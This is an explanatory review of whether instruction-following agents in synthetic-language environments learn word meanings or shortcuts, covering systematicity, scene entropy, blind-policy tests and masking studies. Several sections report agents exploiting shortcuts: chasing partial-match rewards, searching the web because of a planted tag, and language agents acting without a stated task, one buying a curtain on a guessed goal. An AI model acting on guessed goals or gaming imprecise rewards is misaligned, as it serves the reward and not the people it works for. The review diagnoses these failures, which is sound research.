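# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained on synthetic languages learn to use language, or only shortcuts to reward?

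## What are these agents, and what would count as learning a language?

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings, receives an instruction in words and chooses actions to carry it out. The surroundings may be a maze drawn on a grid, a simulated room or, for a robot, a real table. Many such agents learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, where their instructions come in a synthetic language, a small artificial language whose sentences a program generates from templates or a grammar. "Put the red ball next to the box" is a typical sentence. Trained agents often carry out nearly every instruction of this kind. They may have learned what "red" and "next to" mean and how such words combine, or they may have learned a shortcut, meaning a rule that earns reward on the training and test tasks but fails once some incidental pattern in those tasks disappears.

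Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step of an episode, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. No teacher shows the agent the right action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. The standard aim, as given in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted future reward. Discounting means a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number below 1, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one.

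Researchers write the policy of an agent that takes instructions as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. In practice, the network usually carries a memory of earlier observations as well, because a single observation rarely shows the whole world. The reward has to depend on the instruction too, because lifting a ball can be correct under one instruction and wrong under another. *DexWAC* (2026), which describes a system for training robot hands, combines the policy and this reward in one objective: maximise the expected sum of γᵗ · r(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁, ℓ), averaged over the instructions the agent is likely to receive, where x is the state of the world. *CoachSI* (2026) also conditions its robot policy on an observation and an instruction.

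This objective measures only outcomes. A policy that ignored ℓ would score perfectly if the scene always revealed the task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what it calls scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. A policy that treated each sentence as an arbitrary code would also score perfectly if every test sentence had appeared in training.

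What an agent can learn about a word depends on which contrasts its training includes. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, an early DeepMind paper (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), describes an episode with the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder". The rooms contain a pink striped ladder, an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, and only the first earns a positive reward. The agent needs "striped" and "ladder", but it can ignore "pink" because there is only one striped ladder. The colour word matters only in episodes with different wrong objects.

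### Why a program writes the instructions

Learning by trial and error takes many episodes. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues placed an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a single word naming one of them. With reward as its only signal, the agent learned nothing even after millions of episodes. It learned once they added side tasks, such as predicting the next image from the current image and the chosen action, but it still needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of word learning. Paying people to write an instruction for each episode and judge the attempt would be far too expensive.

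A program can write an instruction that fits the scene and then check whether the result satisfies it. Jiang and colleagues describe the checker as a function Ψ that takes a state of the world and an instruction, and returns 1 if the state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. That output can serve as the reward.

Synthetic languages also give experimenters more control. Experimenters know exactly what each sentence means and which sentences the agent has seen, so they can keep a chosen combination of words out of training and test the agent on it later. The drawback is limited variety, because the agent only receives sentences that the grammar can produce.

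### BabyAI: a small world and its grammar

The best-known platform of this kind is BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a two-dimensional grid world with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 cells in front of it. It can move, pick up and drop objects, and unlock a door with a key of the same colour. The easiest tasks take place in one room of 6 by 6 cells, the hardest in a maze of nine such rooms. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the whole instruction. The reward is 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps it took and n_max the number it was allowed, so an agent that finishes in half the allowed steps earns 0.55.

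The instructions come from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a placeholder with words or with further placeholders. To build "put the red ball next to the box on your left":

1. Start with the placeholder for a sentence and choose its simplest form, a single clause.
2. Choose one of the four kinds of clause: "go to", "pick up", "open" or "put … next to …". The last has two gaps. The first gap takes a ball, a box or a key, and the second takes any of these or a door.
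3. Fill the first gap. Every description consists of an article, an optional colour, a noun and an optional location. Choosing "the", "red", "ball" and no location gives "the red ball".
4. Fill the second gap with "the", no colour, "box" and "on your left".

An instruction can have one clause or more. The word "and" joins two clauses, while "then" or "after you" also sets their order, as in "put the red ball next to the box on your left, then open a door". A verifier checks whether the agent's actions fulfil the instruction, and it accepts any door for "a door".

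The language uses 31 different words. Each noun can be described in 70 ways, by combining two articles with seven colour options and five location options, each including the option to leave it out. Four nouns and four kinds of clause then give 59,360 single clauses, and joining clauses brings the total to the 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report.

An agent can meet only a small fraction of those sentences in training, so a long test sentence drawn at random will almost always be new. Success on such a sentence is weaker evidence of recombination than it seems, because the agent has probably met each of its phrases many times. A real test of recombination has to withhold something from training on purpose, such as every sentence that mentions a yellow key. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) rebuilt BabyAI for this reason in *FOSSIL*. Their version, BabyAI-XGen,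 lets the experimenter define separate training and test tasks, including tests on colour-shape pairings that never occurred in training.

The original platform has 19 levels, each a distribution over pairs of an instruction and a starting scene. In GoToObj the room contains only one object, so, as Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out, an agent can solve the level without understanding language. GoToLocal adds other objects, so the agent has to use the description. Later levels add mazes, locked doors, locations and sequences of commands. The last level, BossLevel, requires all the skills at once, including taking steps that the instruction leaves out, such as finding the key to a locked door. Even on the simpler levels, agents needed far more training data than a human teacher could supply.

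BabyAI remains in wide use. EnvPool's *Minigrid* page lists 96 BabyAI environments in version 3.0.0 of the library, and *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) provides 170 datasets of expert behaviour that cover every level. Much of BabyAI is now easy for agents built on large language models, which can read the grid as a text description. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) used only one of the five BabyAI tasks in a current benchmark because a standard language-model agent had already saturated the other four. These agents learned English in pretraining, so their scores don't show what an agent can learn about language from reward alone.

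### Three things an agent might learn

If an agent has learned to obey a few thousand BabyAI sentences, its response to a new one, such as "put the red ball next to the green box", depends on what it learned from the others.

The agent may have learned to treat each training sentence as a task label, an arbitrary code for a memorised behaviour, without using the sentence's parts. A new sentence then has no behaviour attached to it. The network will still produce actions, but they may be aimless or may belong to a training sentence that resembles the new one. This worry also applies outside toy worlds. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes language in most of the robot policies it reviews as primarily a task identifier.

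The agent may instead have learned the meanings of single words. "Red", "green", "ball", "box" and "put" each affect its behaviour in roughly the right way wherever they occur. Given the new sentence, it would look for red things, green things, balls and boxes, and try to bring two objects together. But it would respond in the same way to "put the green ball next to the red box", which contains the same words. It would succeed in a room with one ball and one box, but would have to guess in a room with balls and boxes of both colours.

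To do better, the agent needs rules for combining words: a colour word describes the noun after it, and the object named first is the one to move. An agent with both the words and the rules would carry out the new sentence as reliably as the old ones.

Researchers can build these differences into an agent's input. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019) compared three ways of encoding instructions for an agent that played a game: a separate code for each instruction, an unordered collection of its words, and a network that processed the words in order. Agents using either of the word-based encodings predicted human players' actions better and won more games than agents using separate codes, and the advantage grew with the number of instructions. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with agents that rearranged objects by giving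 themselves instructions. These agents struggled to learn the tasks when the instructions were codes with no parts instead of sentences.

Such comparisons show that the structure of language is useful to a learner that receives it, but not that every learner given words uses their structure. A network that reads "put the red ball next to the green box" word by word can still treat the whole string as a label.

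An agent can also learn the rule for one construction and miss it for another. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on instructions to find something that is "not a box", with only a few different nouns after "not". When "not" came before a noun that the agent had met only in positive instructions, it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. They suspect that the agent had learned "not x" as "one of the other objects that appeared with 'not' in training". That reading earns full reward in training but fails for any other noun.

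### Systematicity

The label-learner lacks what is usually called systematicity. The term entered this debate in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of neural networks as models of the mind. In Hill and colleagues' version of the paper's example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it before, because the two sentences have the same parts.

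Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveller can memorise any line without the others, and so could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position, but an agent that has only task labels is.

They add that systematicity belongs to syntax and not to vocabulary. Words are like entries in a phrase book, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". So if an agent fails on a word it has never encountered, that doesn't show that it lacks systematicity. They also tie systematicity to compositionality, the principle that a word makes about the same contribution to each expression it appears in. Idioms break this principle, which is why knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help with "kicked the bucket".

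Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from the systematicity of thought that mental representations must have parts, as sentences do. They also concluded that the mind is therefore not a neural network of the kind then popular, except perhaps as the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. Researchers who train agents can use systematicity as a test without accepting that conclusion. Hill and colleagues treat systematicity as a matter of degree. They note that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic either, and ask when a network generalises as the structure of language implies it should. In this practical sense, an agent generalises systematically when it responds correctly to new combinations of words that it learned in other combinations.

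### Four kinds of transfer

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) counts generalising to unseen instructions as part of being an effective instruction-following agent. "Unseen" can mean several things, and recent work has not always distinguished them. For example, *MESA* (2026), a framework for evaluating robot policies, notes that benchmarks often define "language following" imprecisely.

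Transfer to new combinations is the case that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The words are familiar and only their arrangement is new.

Transfer to new wordings is a separate problem. "Leave the crimson ball beside the crate" describes an ordinary BabyAI task, but BabyAI's grammar doesn't include the words "leave", "crimson", "beside" or "crate". An agent trained from scratch on BabyAI has learned nothing about those words, however systematic it may be. An agent with a pretrained language encoder, a network trained on ordinary text that turns an instruction into numbers for the agent to use, might cope because the encoder may represent "crimson" and "red" similarly. That success would come largely from training on text rather than from reward.

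Tests of transfer to new environments keep the language fixed and change the world. The change may be as small as swapping two objects or as large as moving from a simulator to a real kitchen. An agent that learned to walk to the left-hand corner on hearing "red ball" would fail if the ball were swapped with another object.

Human partners introduce all of these changes at once, along with others. They leave things out, refer to what has just happened, correct themselves and react to what the agent does. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues hoped that BabyAI would eventually lead to training with a person in the loop, but its teacher is a program. This simulated teacher has direct access to the structure of each instruction and never has to interpret a sentence.

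Success at one kind of transfer is poor evidence of success at another. In *APT* (2026), the robot policy π0.5 handled substituted verbs and nouns almost perfectly when given one instruction at a time, but failed when a single prompt joined two tasks it could do separately. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its agents separately on reworded instructions and on new combinations of goals.

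Guo and colleagues tested the same policy on familiar instructions after swapping the objects' positions, and on new combinations of familiar words with the layout unchanged. They scored whether it went for the right target, regardless of how smoothly it moved. On instructions about colour, size and shape, π0.5 scored 100 out of 100 under training conditions, 77.5 after the swap and 32.4 on the new combinations. On instructions about spatial relations such as "to the left of", it scored lower after the swap (45.5) than on the new combinations (58.0).

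## How can an agent succeed without understanding its instructions?

π0.5 did much worse on new combinations of familiar words, so its perfect score under training conditions must have depended partly on something other than word meanings. This commonly happens in three ways. The scene can reveal the task, so that the agent barely needs the instruction. The agent can treat the instruction as a code that selects a memorised behaviour. Or the task can offer rewards that the agent can collect without reading the instruction.

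### The scene gives the task away

Suppose that 80% of an agent's scenes allow only one task, such as opening the single box in a room, and the other 20% allow two equally likely tasks. An agent that doesn't understand its instructions can do the only possible task in the first group and guess in the second. If it always completes the task it chooses, it succeeds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of episodes, so a score of 90% on these scenes is no evidence of language use. Understanding the instructions could add at most ten percentage points.

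Guo and colleagues calculate scene entropy, the uncertainty left once the scene is known, in bits:

H(T|S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that take place in scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those demonstrations that carry out task t. Different wordings of one instruction count as one task, and small random shifts in the objects' positions don't create a new scene. A scene contributes 0 bits if it has one task, 1 bit if it has two equally common tasks, and 4 bits if it has 16 equally common tasks, each weighted by p(s). The example above therefore has a scene entropy of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits.

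RoboFollow, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built, has 75 training tasks with equal numbers of demonstrations. They fall into six scene groups: four with 16 tasks each, one with 7 and one with 4. (The paper's main text prints one 16 too many, but only these six groups add up to 75.) The calculation is:

H(T|S) = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

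By the same definition, LIBERO, an older benchmark of simulated robot tasks, averages only 0.880 bits across its four suites of ten tasks each. Every task in the Spatial and Object suites has its own scene, so the entropy is 0. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. The Long suite has 0.200 bits, which would result if two tasks shared a scene and the other eight each had their own.

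These groupings also determine the best score a policy could reach without seeing the instructions. Its best strategy is to do the most common task in each scene. If all tasks are equally common, its best possible score is the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks, which is 6/75, or 8%, for RoboFollow and 10% for LIBERO's Goal suite.

We can check this arithmetic against an experiment by Lian, Yu and colleagues (*LangForce*, 2026). They trained a robot policy on all four LIBERO suites with the instructions hidden and compared it with a policy that received them.

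| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy (bits) | Ceiling without instructions | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 0.200 | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 3.322 | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The blind policy came close to its ceiling on three suites but fell about ten points short on Spatial. The gap may exist because scene entropy depends on how the designers specified each scene, while a policy has only camera images, in which different scenes may look alike. A reader could not tell from the Object results alone which policy had received instructions.

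Scene entropy measures how much information the instruction has to supply, while the blind ceiling is the highest score a policy can reach without the instruction. If every scene in a benchmark has two tasks, one nine times as common as the other, a blind policy reaches 90%, as in the first example, but the scene entropy is 0.469 bits instead of 0.2. Readers need the ceiling to interpret a success rate.

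So far this shows only that a blind policy can score well. It doesn't follow that a policy with access to the instructions will ignore them. *APT* gives a short argument for why it might, in the case of policies that learn by imitating demonstrations:

1. Let v be what the policy sees, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. The instruction's value for predicting the action is H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ), the drop in uncertainty about the action once ℓ is known.
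2. This quantity is the mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v, a), the drop in uncertainty about the instruction once the action is known.
3. That drop can't exceed H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty that was there to begin with. If the scene almost determines the instruction, H(ℓ|v) is at most some small number ε.
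4. The lowest training loss that a blind policy can reach is therefore within ε of the lowest loss that a reading policy can reach.

The blind policy is also simpler, and *APT* concludes that training tends to drift towards it. The inequality shows that training gives a policy little incentive to read its instructions, but it doesn't prove the drift, which depends on how networks learn. The LIBERO results suggest that the drift is not inevitable, since a policy trained with instructions on the same mixture of suites reached 97.4% on Goal, where it had to use them. Agents that learn from reward have a similarly weak incentive to read. In the 80/20 example, reading makes no difference to the reward in four episodes out of five.

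The problem can persist even when the scenery varies. Lian and colleagues also trained a blind policy on two large collections of real robot demonstrations from diverse settings. Its training loss was 0.13, against 0.08 for the policy with instructions, so it could predict much of the demonstrated behaviour from images alone. It almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes. The visual cues it had learned were specific to the recordings.

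Language models that act as agents can also get hints from the record of what they have already done. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 situations from partway through three kinds of simulated task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and the list of available actions, and told the models they could ask a clarifying question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still chose an action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, a text-based household, in 94.6% in WebShop, a mock online shop, and in 36.7% in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments. In ALFWorld, the rate was 99.7% when the history suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it, and 28.9% when a choice of object or destination was still open.

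An action taken without a task can be reasonable if it would serve any plausible goal, but many of these actions would not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and in 920 cases its response mentioned that the requirements were missing. A second language model, acting as judge, classed all 920 of those actions as dependent on the missing goal. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no stated goal, inferred from its own earlier click on "grey" that the customer wanted grey, and bought a curtain.

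Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this behaviour. They trained seven open models on successful demonstrations with complete task descriptions and tracked attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input as it produces an output. Attention to the task description fell overall, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention is an indirect measure, since later parts of the input can also carry information about the task. They therefore also swapped in a new task that made the demonstrated action wrong. In most settings, models repeated the old action more often as training went on. One small model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same changes after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further by rewarding its successful outputs or actions.

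An additional training penalty reduced the problem. It applied when a demonstrated response became less closely tied to its own task, relative to a different task in the same situation. For one model, average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The gain depended on using a similar task for the comparison; tasks picked at random gave results close to those of ordinary training. This fits the previous section's point about contrasts, since an agent can easily rule out an unrelated task without reading carefully.

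### Text serves as a code

High scene entropy forces an agent to use its instructions, but not to understand them. In a scene with 16 tasks, the instruction has to supply four bits. The numbers 1 to 16 would work as well as 16 English sentences if the agent had learned which behaviour each number stood for. LIBERO's Goal suite has ten tasks, so ten such codes would be enough. A success rate of 97.4% with instructions and 9.8% without them therefore doesn't show that the policy has learned what "bowl" means.

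Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested how far an agent can get when text is only a code. They used 12 text adventure games, including *Zork I*, in which the player reads descriptions of places and objects and replies with commands such as "open trap". People wrote these texts, and most describe the game world rather than give instructions. The experiment therefore bears on synthetic instructions indirectly, by showing whether an agent must use the meaning of text at all to learn from reward.

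Their agent was standard for such games. At each step it received a list of the commands that would work. One network turned the description into a vector (a list of numbers), and another did the same for each command. The agent used each pair of vectors to estimate the command's future reward, and it favoured commands with high estimates. Both networks learned from the game's score.

In the altered version, Yao and colleagues replaced these networks with a hash function, which converts any text into an effectively arbitrary number. That number determined a random vector, which stayed fixed throughout training. The same text always produced the same vector, but changing a single word produced an unrelated one. The agent could still recognise a description it had seen before, but it could not tell that two descriptions were similar or shared a word.

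The hashed agent did slightly better, with an average final score of .25 as a share of each game's maximum, against .21 for the agent with text. It scored lower on only one game, *Zork I* (35.5 points against 39.4), and nearly doubled the text agent's score on *Pentari* (51.9 against 26.5). A third version, which kept the text of the commands but reduced each description to the location's name, scored only .12. The details of the descriptions were therefore useful, but mainly for telling situations apart. The hashed and text agents also scored similarly when Yao and colleagues added randomness to the games, although both scored lower than before.

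They trace the result partly to the set-up. The agent was trained and tested on the same game, so it could memorise which commands had earned rewards in which situations. The list of valid commands kept the number of options small enough to make this possible. Memorised codes would have been much less useful to an agent that had to write its own commands or play games it had never seen.

A transfer test supports this explanation. Yao and colleagues took the text-processing networks from agents trained on *Zork I*, froze them, and trained the rest of each agent for 10,000 steps on *Zork III*, a similar game with a maximum of 7 points. The hashed agent scored about 0.3 points, the same as an agent trained from scratch, because random vectors contain nothing learned from the first game. The ordinary text agent scored lower. Its networks had learned only what helped to predict reward in *Zork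 I*, which seems to have hindered it in *Zork III*.

One agent did transfer what it learned on *Zork I* to *Zork III*. During training on *Zork I*, it also had to work out which command had led from one description to the next. It scored about 1 point on *Zork III*, while the best agent trained only on that game scored roughly 0.4 after ten times as many steps. On the original 12 games, its average score was .23, between those of the ordinary and hashed agents. Scores on the training games barely indicated which agent had learned something reusable. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the scores are low and come from a single pair of games.

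A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), qualified the finding and argued that codes and text representations solve different problems. A code is good at separating situations that look alike. In *Zork I*, descriptions of the same situation with and without "lantern" in the player's inventory differ by one word, but the player without the lantern dies in the dark. A network that processes text may give the two descriptions nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same value. A code also helps when the current description leaves out something important, such as where the player last saw the lantern.

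Gu and colleagues gave a text agent an additional code that summarised its location and the latest description of every place it had visited. On six games, chosen because they probably hide important information from the player, the average score rose from .28 to .36. When they removed the text networks and kept only the codes, the average dropped to .21, and the score on *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1. Using perfect codes taken from inside the game raised the average only to .22, so poor codes didn't cause the drop.

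Gu and colleagues point out that codes alone worked in 2021 because the earlier agent had a separate code for each of three pieces of text: the latest message, the inventory and the description of the location. Two situations with the same inventory still shared a third of their representation. With one code for the whole situation, even leaving a window ajar produces a new code, and the agent has to learn the value of each command again. Text networks avoid this by giving similar vectors to similar descriptions.

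Gu and colleagues call this a benefit of semantics. The experiment shows at least a benefit of structure, but it doesn't separate structure from semantics. To a network trained from scratch, a word like "lantern" starts out as an arbitrary code, with no more meaning than a number. Text helps the network because the same codes recur across descriptions, so experience with one description can inform its response to another. That is necessary for learning word meanings from reward, but an agent can benefit from overlap between sentences and still get the meaning of a particular word wrong.

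Instructions can also act as codes in recent robot policies. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two routes from instruction to action. In the first, the instruction helps the policy locate the named object in the current image. In the second, it directly triggers a familiar movement. Both routes lead to the same place as long as objects stay where they were in training, but once an object has moved, the second leads to its old position. Making a policy more responsive to language can strengthen both routes, so it doesn't necessarily make the policy better at following instructions.

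### Reward arrives without reading

In some tasks the agent has to find its instructions. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied cooking games in TextWorld, a system that generates text games. Each game opens with a message telling the player to check the cookbook in the kitchen, and the cookbook contains the recipe. In one example the recipe is to chop and fry a red potato. The player earns one point each for picking up the potato, chopping it, frying it, preparing the meal and eating it, but none for opening the cookbook.

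The agent was GATA, then among the best for these games. It maintained a graph of facts about the game, which could include requirements such as "apple needs cut". Tuli and colleagues trained it on either 20 or 100 games at two levels of difficulty, and tested it on 20 new games per level. In each setting, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of the 20 test games, so it usually had no way of knowing what it was supposed to cook.

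They then trained agents on games with the instructions removed, including the recipe and the message about the cookbook. Scores hardly changed. Agents could still earn points because the games reward single steps, some of which are easy to guess. In the potato example, a raw red potato is the only food in sight at the start, so picking it up is an obvious guess. Guessing works less well for a whole recipe. At the harder level, GATA's completion rate was only about half its share of the available points. Earlier work had reported only points, so an agent that earned three out of four points in every game would have scored 75% without ever finishing a meal.

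The reward scheme helps to explain why the agent left the cookbook closed. Tuli and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a delay of one step reduces the value of every later reward by a tenth. Opening the cookbook takes one step, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can use the recipe to raise its later rewards by more than a ninth. An agent that can't yet use recipes is better off leaving the cookbook closed, but then it gets no practice at using them.

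But lack of practice can't be the full explanation. When Tuli and colleagues forced GATA to open the cookbook at the first step, its scores did not improve, even though the recipe's requirements now appeared in its graph. Agents did better when the researchers translated the instructions into a formal logic and gave them a bonus reward for completing each one, including the instruction to open the cookbook.

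One apparent remedy, rewarding agents for doing what an instruction describes, can create a new shortcut if the reward is imprecise. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) examines this in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player may need a long sequence of correct moves before receiving any reward. The instructions came from game forums. In one room, the player is supposed to go down a ladder, cross to the other side, jump over a skull, grab a key, and return to leave through a door on the left.

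Huang and colleagues gave their baseline agent no reward for following instructions. It learned from the game's own reward and from a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Other agents also earned a reward whenever their behaviour matched a sentence of the instructions. To control how strict the matching was, the researchers compared each agent's path with target paths prepared for every sentence. They also tested a neural network trained on 5,000 annotated clips of the game to judge matches. The learning score in the table reflects how many wins an agent accumulated over training, so faster learners score higher.

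| Additional reward for matching instructions | Learning score | Training runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | .550 | 100% |
| Full matches only | .608 | 100% |
| Partial matches at half the reward | .183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | .051 | 16.7% |
| Matches judged by the trained network | .069 | 16.7% |

Perfect matching gave no statistically significant advantage over the baseline, and all three looser versions were significantly worse. When the order of the sentences didn't matter, the agent kept trying to earn the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door". The door was near the starting point, but it was locked and the agent hadn't fetched the key.

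Huang and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid with learned rewards. A network that uses a single number to score how well a path matches a sentence will usually give a near miss a fairly high score. Even a short sentence such as "cut down the tree" contains two conditions, the action and the object, and an agent can satisfy one without the other. In their mathematical analysis, training pushes the agent towards a successful policy in proportion to the difference between the reward for success and the rewards for partial matches. Partial rewards shrink that difference and also push the agent towards the behaviour that earned them. The reward for success is still higher, so the agent should eventually succeed, but this may take far longer than the training run allows.

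These results come from one game, and the harm depended on the circumstances. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with language rewards learned faster than the baseline. An agent without the curiosity bonus never succeeded until it was given a reward for full matches, and then it succeeded in every run. Even accurate instructions had a drawback, because they described only one solution. The baseline agent found another by jumping off a ledge instead of taking the ladder described in the instructions. BabyAI's checker avoids the problem of partial matches by rewarding the agent only when it has completed the whole instruction, but the agent then has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything.

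When rewards check only the final result, agents can learn shortcuts in the steps before it, and this also happens in current language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which code is useful. In one experiment, they put an irrelevant tag resembling a web index label in front of every factual question. When they then put the same tag in front of grade-school maths problems, the model searched the web in 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of untagged problems. A model trained without the tags searched in 1.5% of the tagged problems.

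Accuracy was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%). The model could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still earn the reward by answering correctly. Another irrelevant cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

The model didn't pick up every cue. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags to the maths problems, the model made little needless use of code on factual questions. During training it had improved greatly at the factual questions but hardly at all at maths, and the researchers suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only once it can use that tool well. The model was also responding partly to what the tags seemed to mean, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues then penalised every tool call that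 a separate language model judged unnecessary. Needless searches on tagged maths problems fell to almost zero, and accuracy did not suffer.

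## Which tests tell language use from a shortcut?

Yang and colleagues could tell that their model had linked a tag to web search because they had planted the tag themselves. Researchers rarely know in advance which shortcut an agent has learned, so they change one part of the task at a time and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should. Each change reveals only some shortcuts.

### Three agents and two objects

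Suppose that agents train in two rooms, each with one object on the left and one on the right. Room 1 has a red ball on the left and a green box on the right, and the instruction names each of them equally often. Room 2 has a red box on the left and a green box on the right, but the instruction is always "go to the red box". Half of the episodes take place in each room. Three agents come out of this training:

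- The blind agent always goes left. It succeeds in half of the episodes in Room 1 and all of those in Room 2, which makes 75%.
- The task-label agent has memorised a direction for each sentence: left for "go to the red ball" and "go to the red box", right for "go to the green box". It guesses if it gets any other instruction or none.
- The compositional agent knows the colour and shape words and how they combine. It guesses only if it gets no instruction.

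The agents then take four tests. In the first, the rooms stay the same but the instruction is blank. In the second, they receive "go to the green box" in Room 2, where they have never received it before. In the third, the two objects in each room swap places. In the fourth, the instruction is "go to the green ball", a combination that did not appear in training. The other object is a red ball in half of these episodes and a green box in the rest, and the target is on the left as often as on the right.

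An agent that picks objects at random scores 50%, so raw scores flatter an agent that has lost everything it learned. A better measure is the share of above-chance performance that it retains:

R = (test − chance) / (training − chance)

R is 1 if the agent does as well as in training, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse than chance.

| Agent | Training | Blank instruction | Counterfactual instruction | Objects swapped | New combination |
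|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 75% | 75% (R = 1) | 0% (R = −2) | 25% (R = −1) | 50% (R = 0) |
| Task-label | 100% | 50% (R = 0) | 100% (R = 1) | 0% (R = −1) | 50% (R = 0) |
| Compositional | 100% | 50% (R = 0) | 100% (R = 1) | 100% (R = 1) | 100% (R = 1) |

A high R with a blank instruction suggests that the agent is using a shortcut. The task-label agent and the compositional agent both drop to chance on this test, so a drop doesn't prove understanding. They also do equally well on the counterfactual instruction. Swapping the objects separates them, but only because this task-label agent memorised directions. If it had linked each whole sentence to a picture of the target, it would have passed the swap test too, and only the new combination would have distinguished it from the compositional agent.

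R should be read alongside the raw scores. The blind agent's −2 is so large partly because the agent was only 25 points above chance in training, and for an agent that had barely learned its task, small differences in score would change R a lot. A negative R is still informative, because an agent that was merely confused would score around chance. An agent that scores well below chance is following some rule that now leads to the wrong object.

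### Blanking the instruction

The simplest version of this test is to delete a trained agent's instruction. If the agent still succeeds, it didn't need the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, did this to three robot policies on the LIBERO benchmark. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

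On LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0 scored only 28.0% without instructions, far below the 90.2% that Lian and colleagues' blind policy reached from the images alone. This shows that π0 depended on receiving a normal instruction, but not that it understood its instructions best. It may have used the instruction as a label, or an empty instruction may have been so unfamiliar that it disrupted the whole network.

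The same ambiguity affects tests that hide only some of the words. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) examined agents that followed written routes through photographs of homes or streets. When direction words such as "left" and "stop" were masked at test time, one outdoor agent's completion rate fell by 90% of its original value. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) describes a similar experiment that masked the words during training as well. Completion still fell significantly but stayed high, probably because the agent learned to infer directions from the rest of the text. Masking words only at test time therefore shows how much a trained agent relies on them, but measuring how much the task requires them means masking them during training too.

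Zhu and colleagues also included a control, in which they masked an equal number of random words. On Room-to-Room, a set of indoor routes, masking nouns cut success by 20% to 38%, while masking random words cut it by 8% to 31%. Outdoors, masking nouns cut completion by 6% to 36%, but masking random words cut it more, by 15% to 55%. Without the control, the outdoor agents would have seemed to pay attention to the objects in their instructions. By contrast, a later masking study, *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023), found that some of the best navigation models relied only on nouns.

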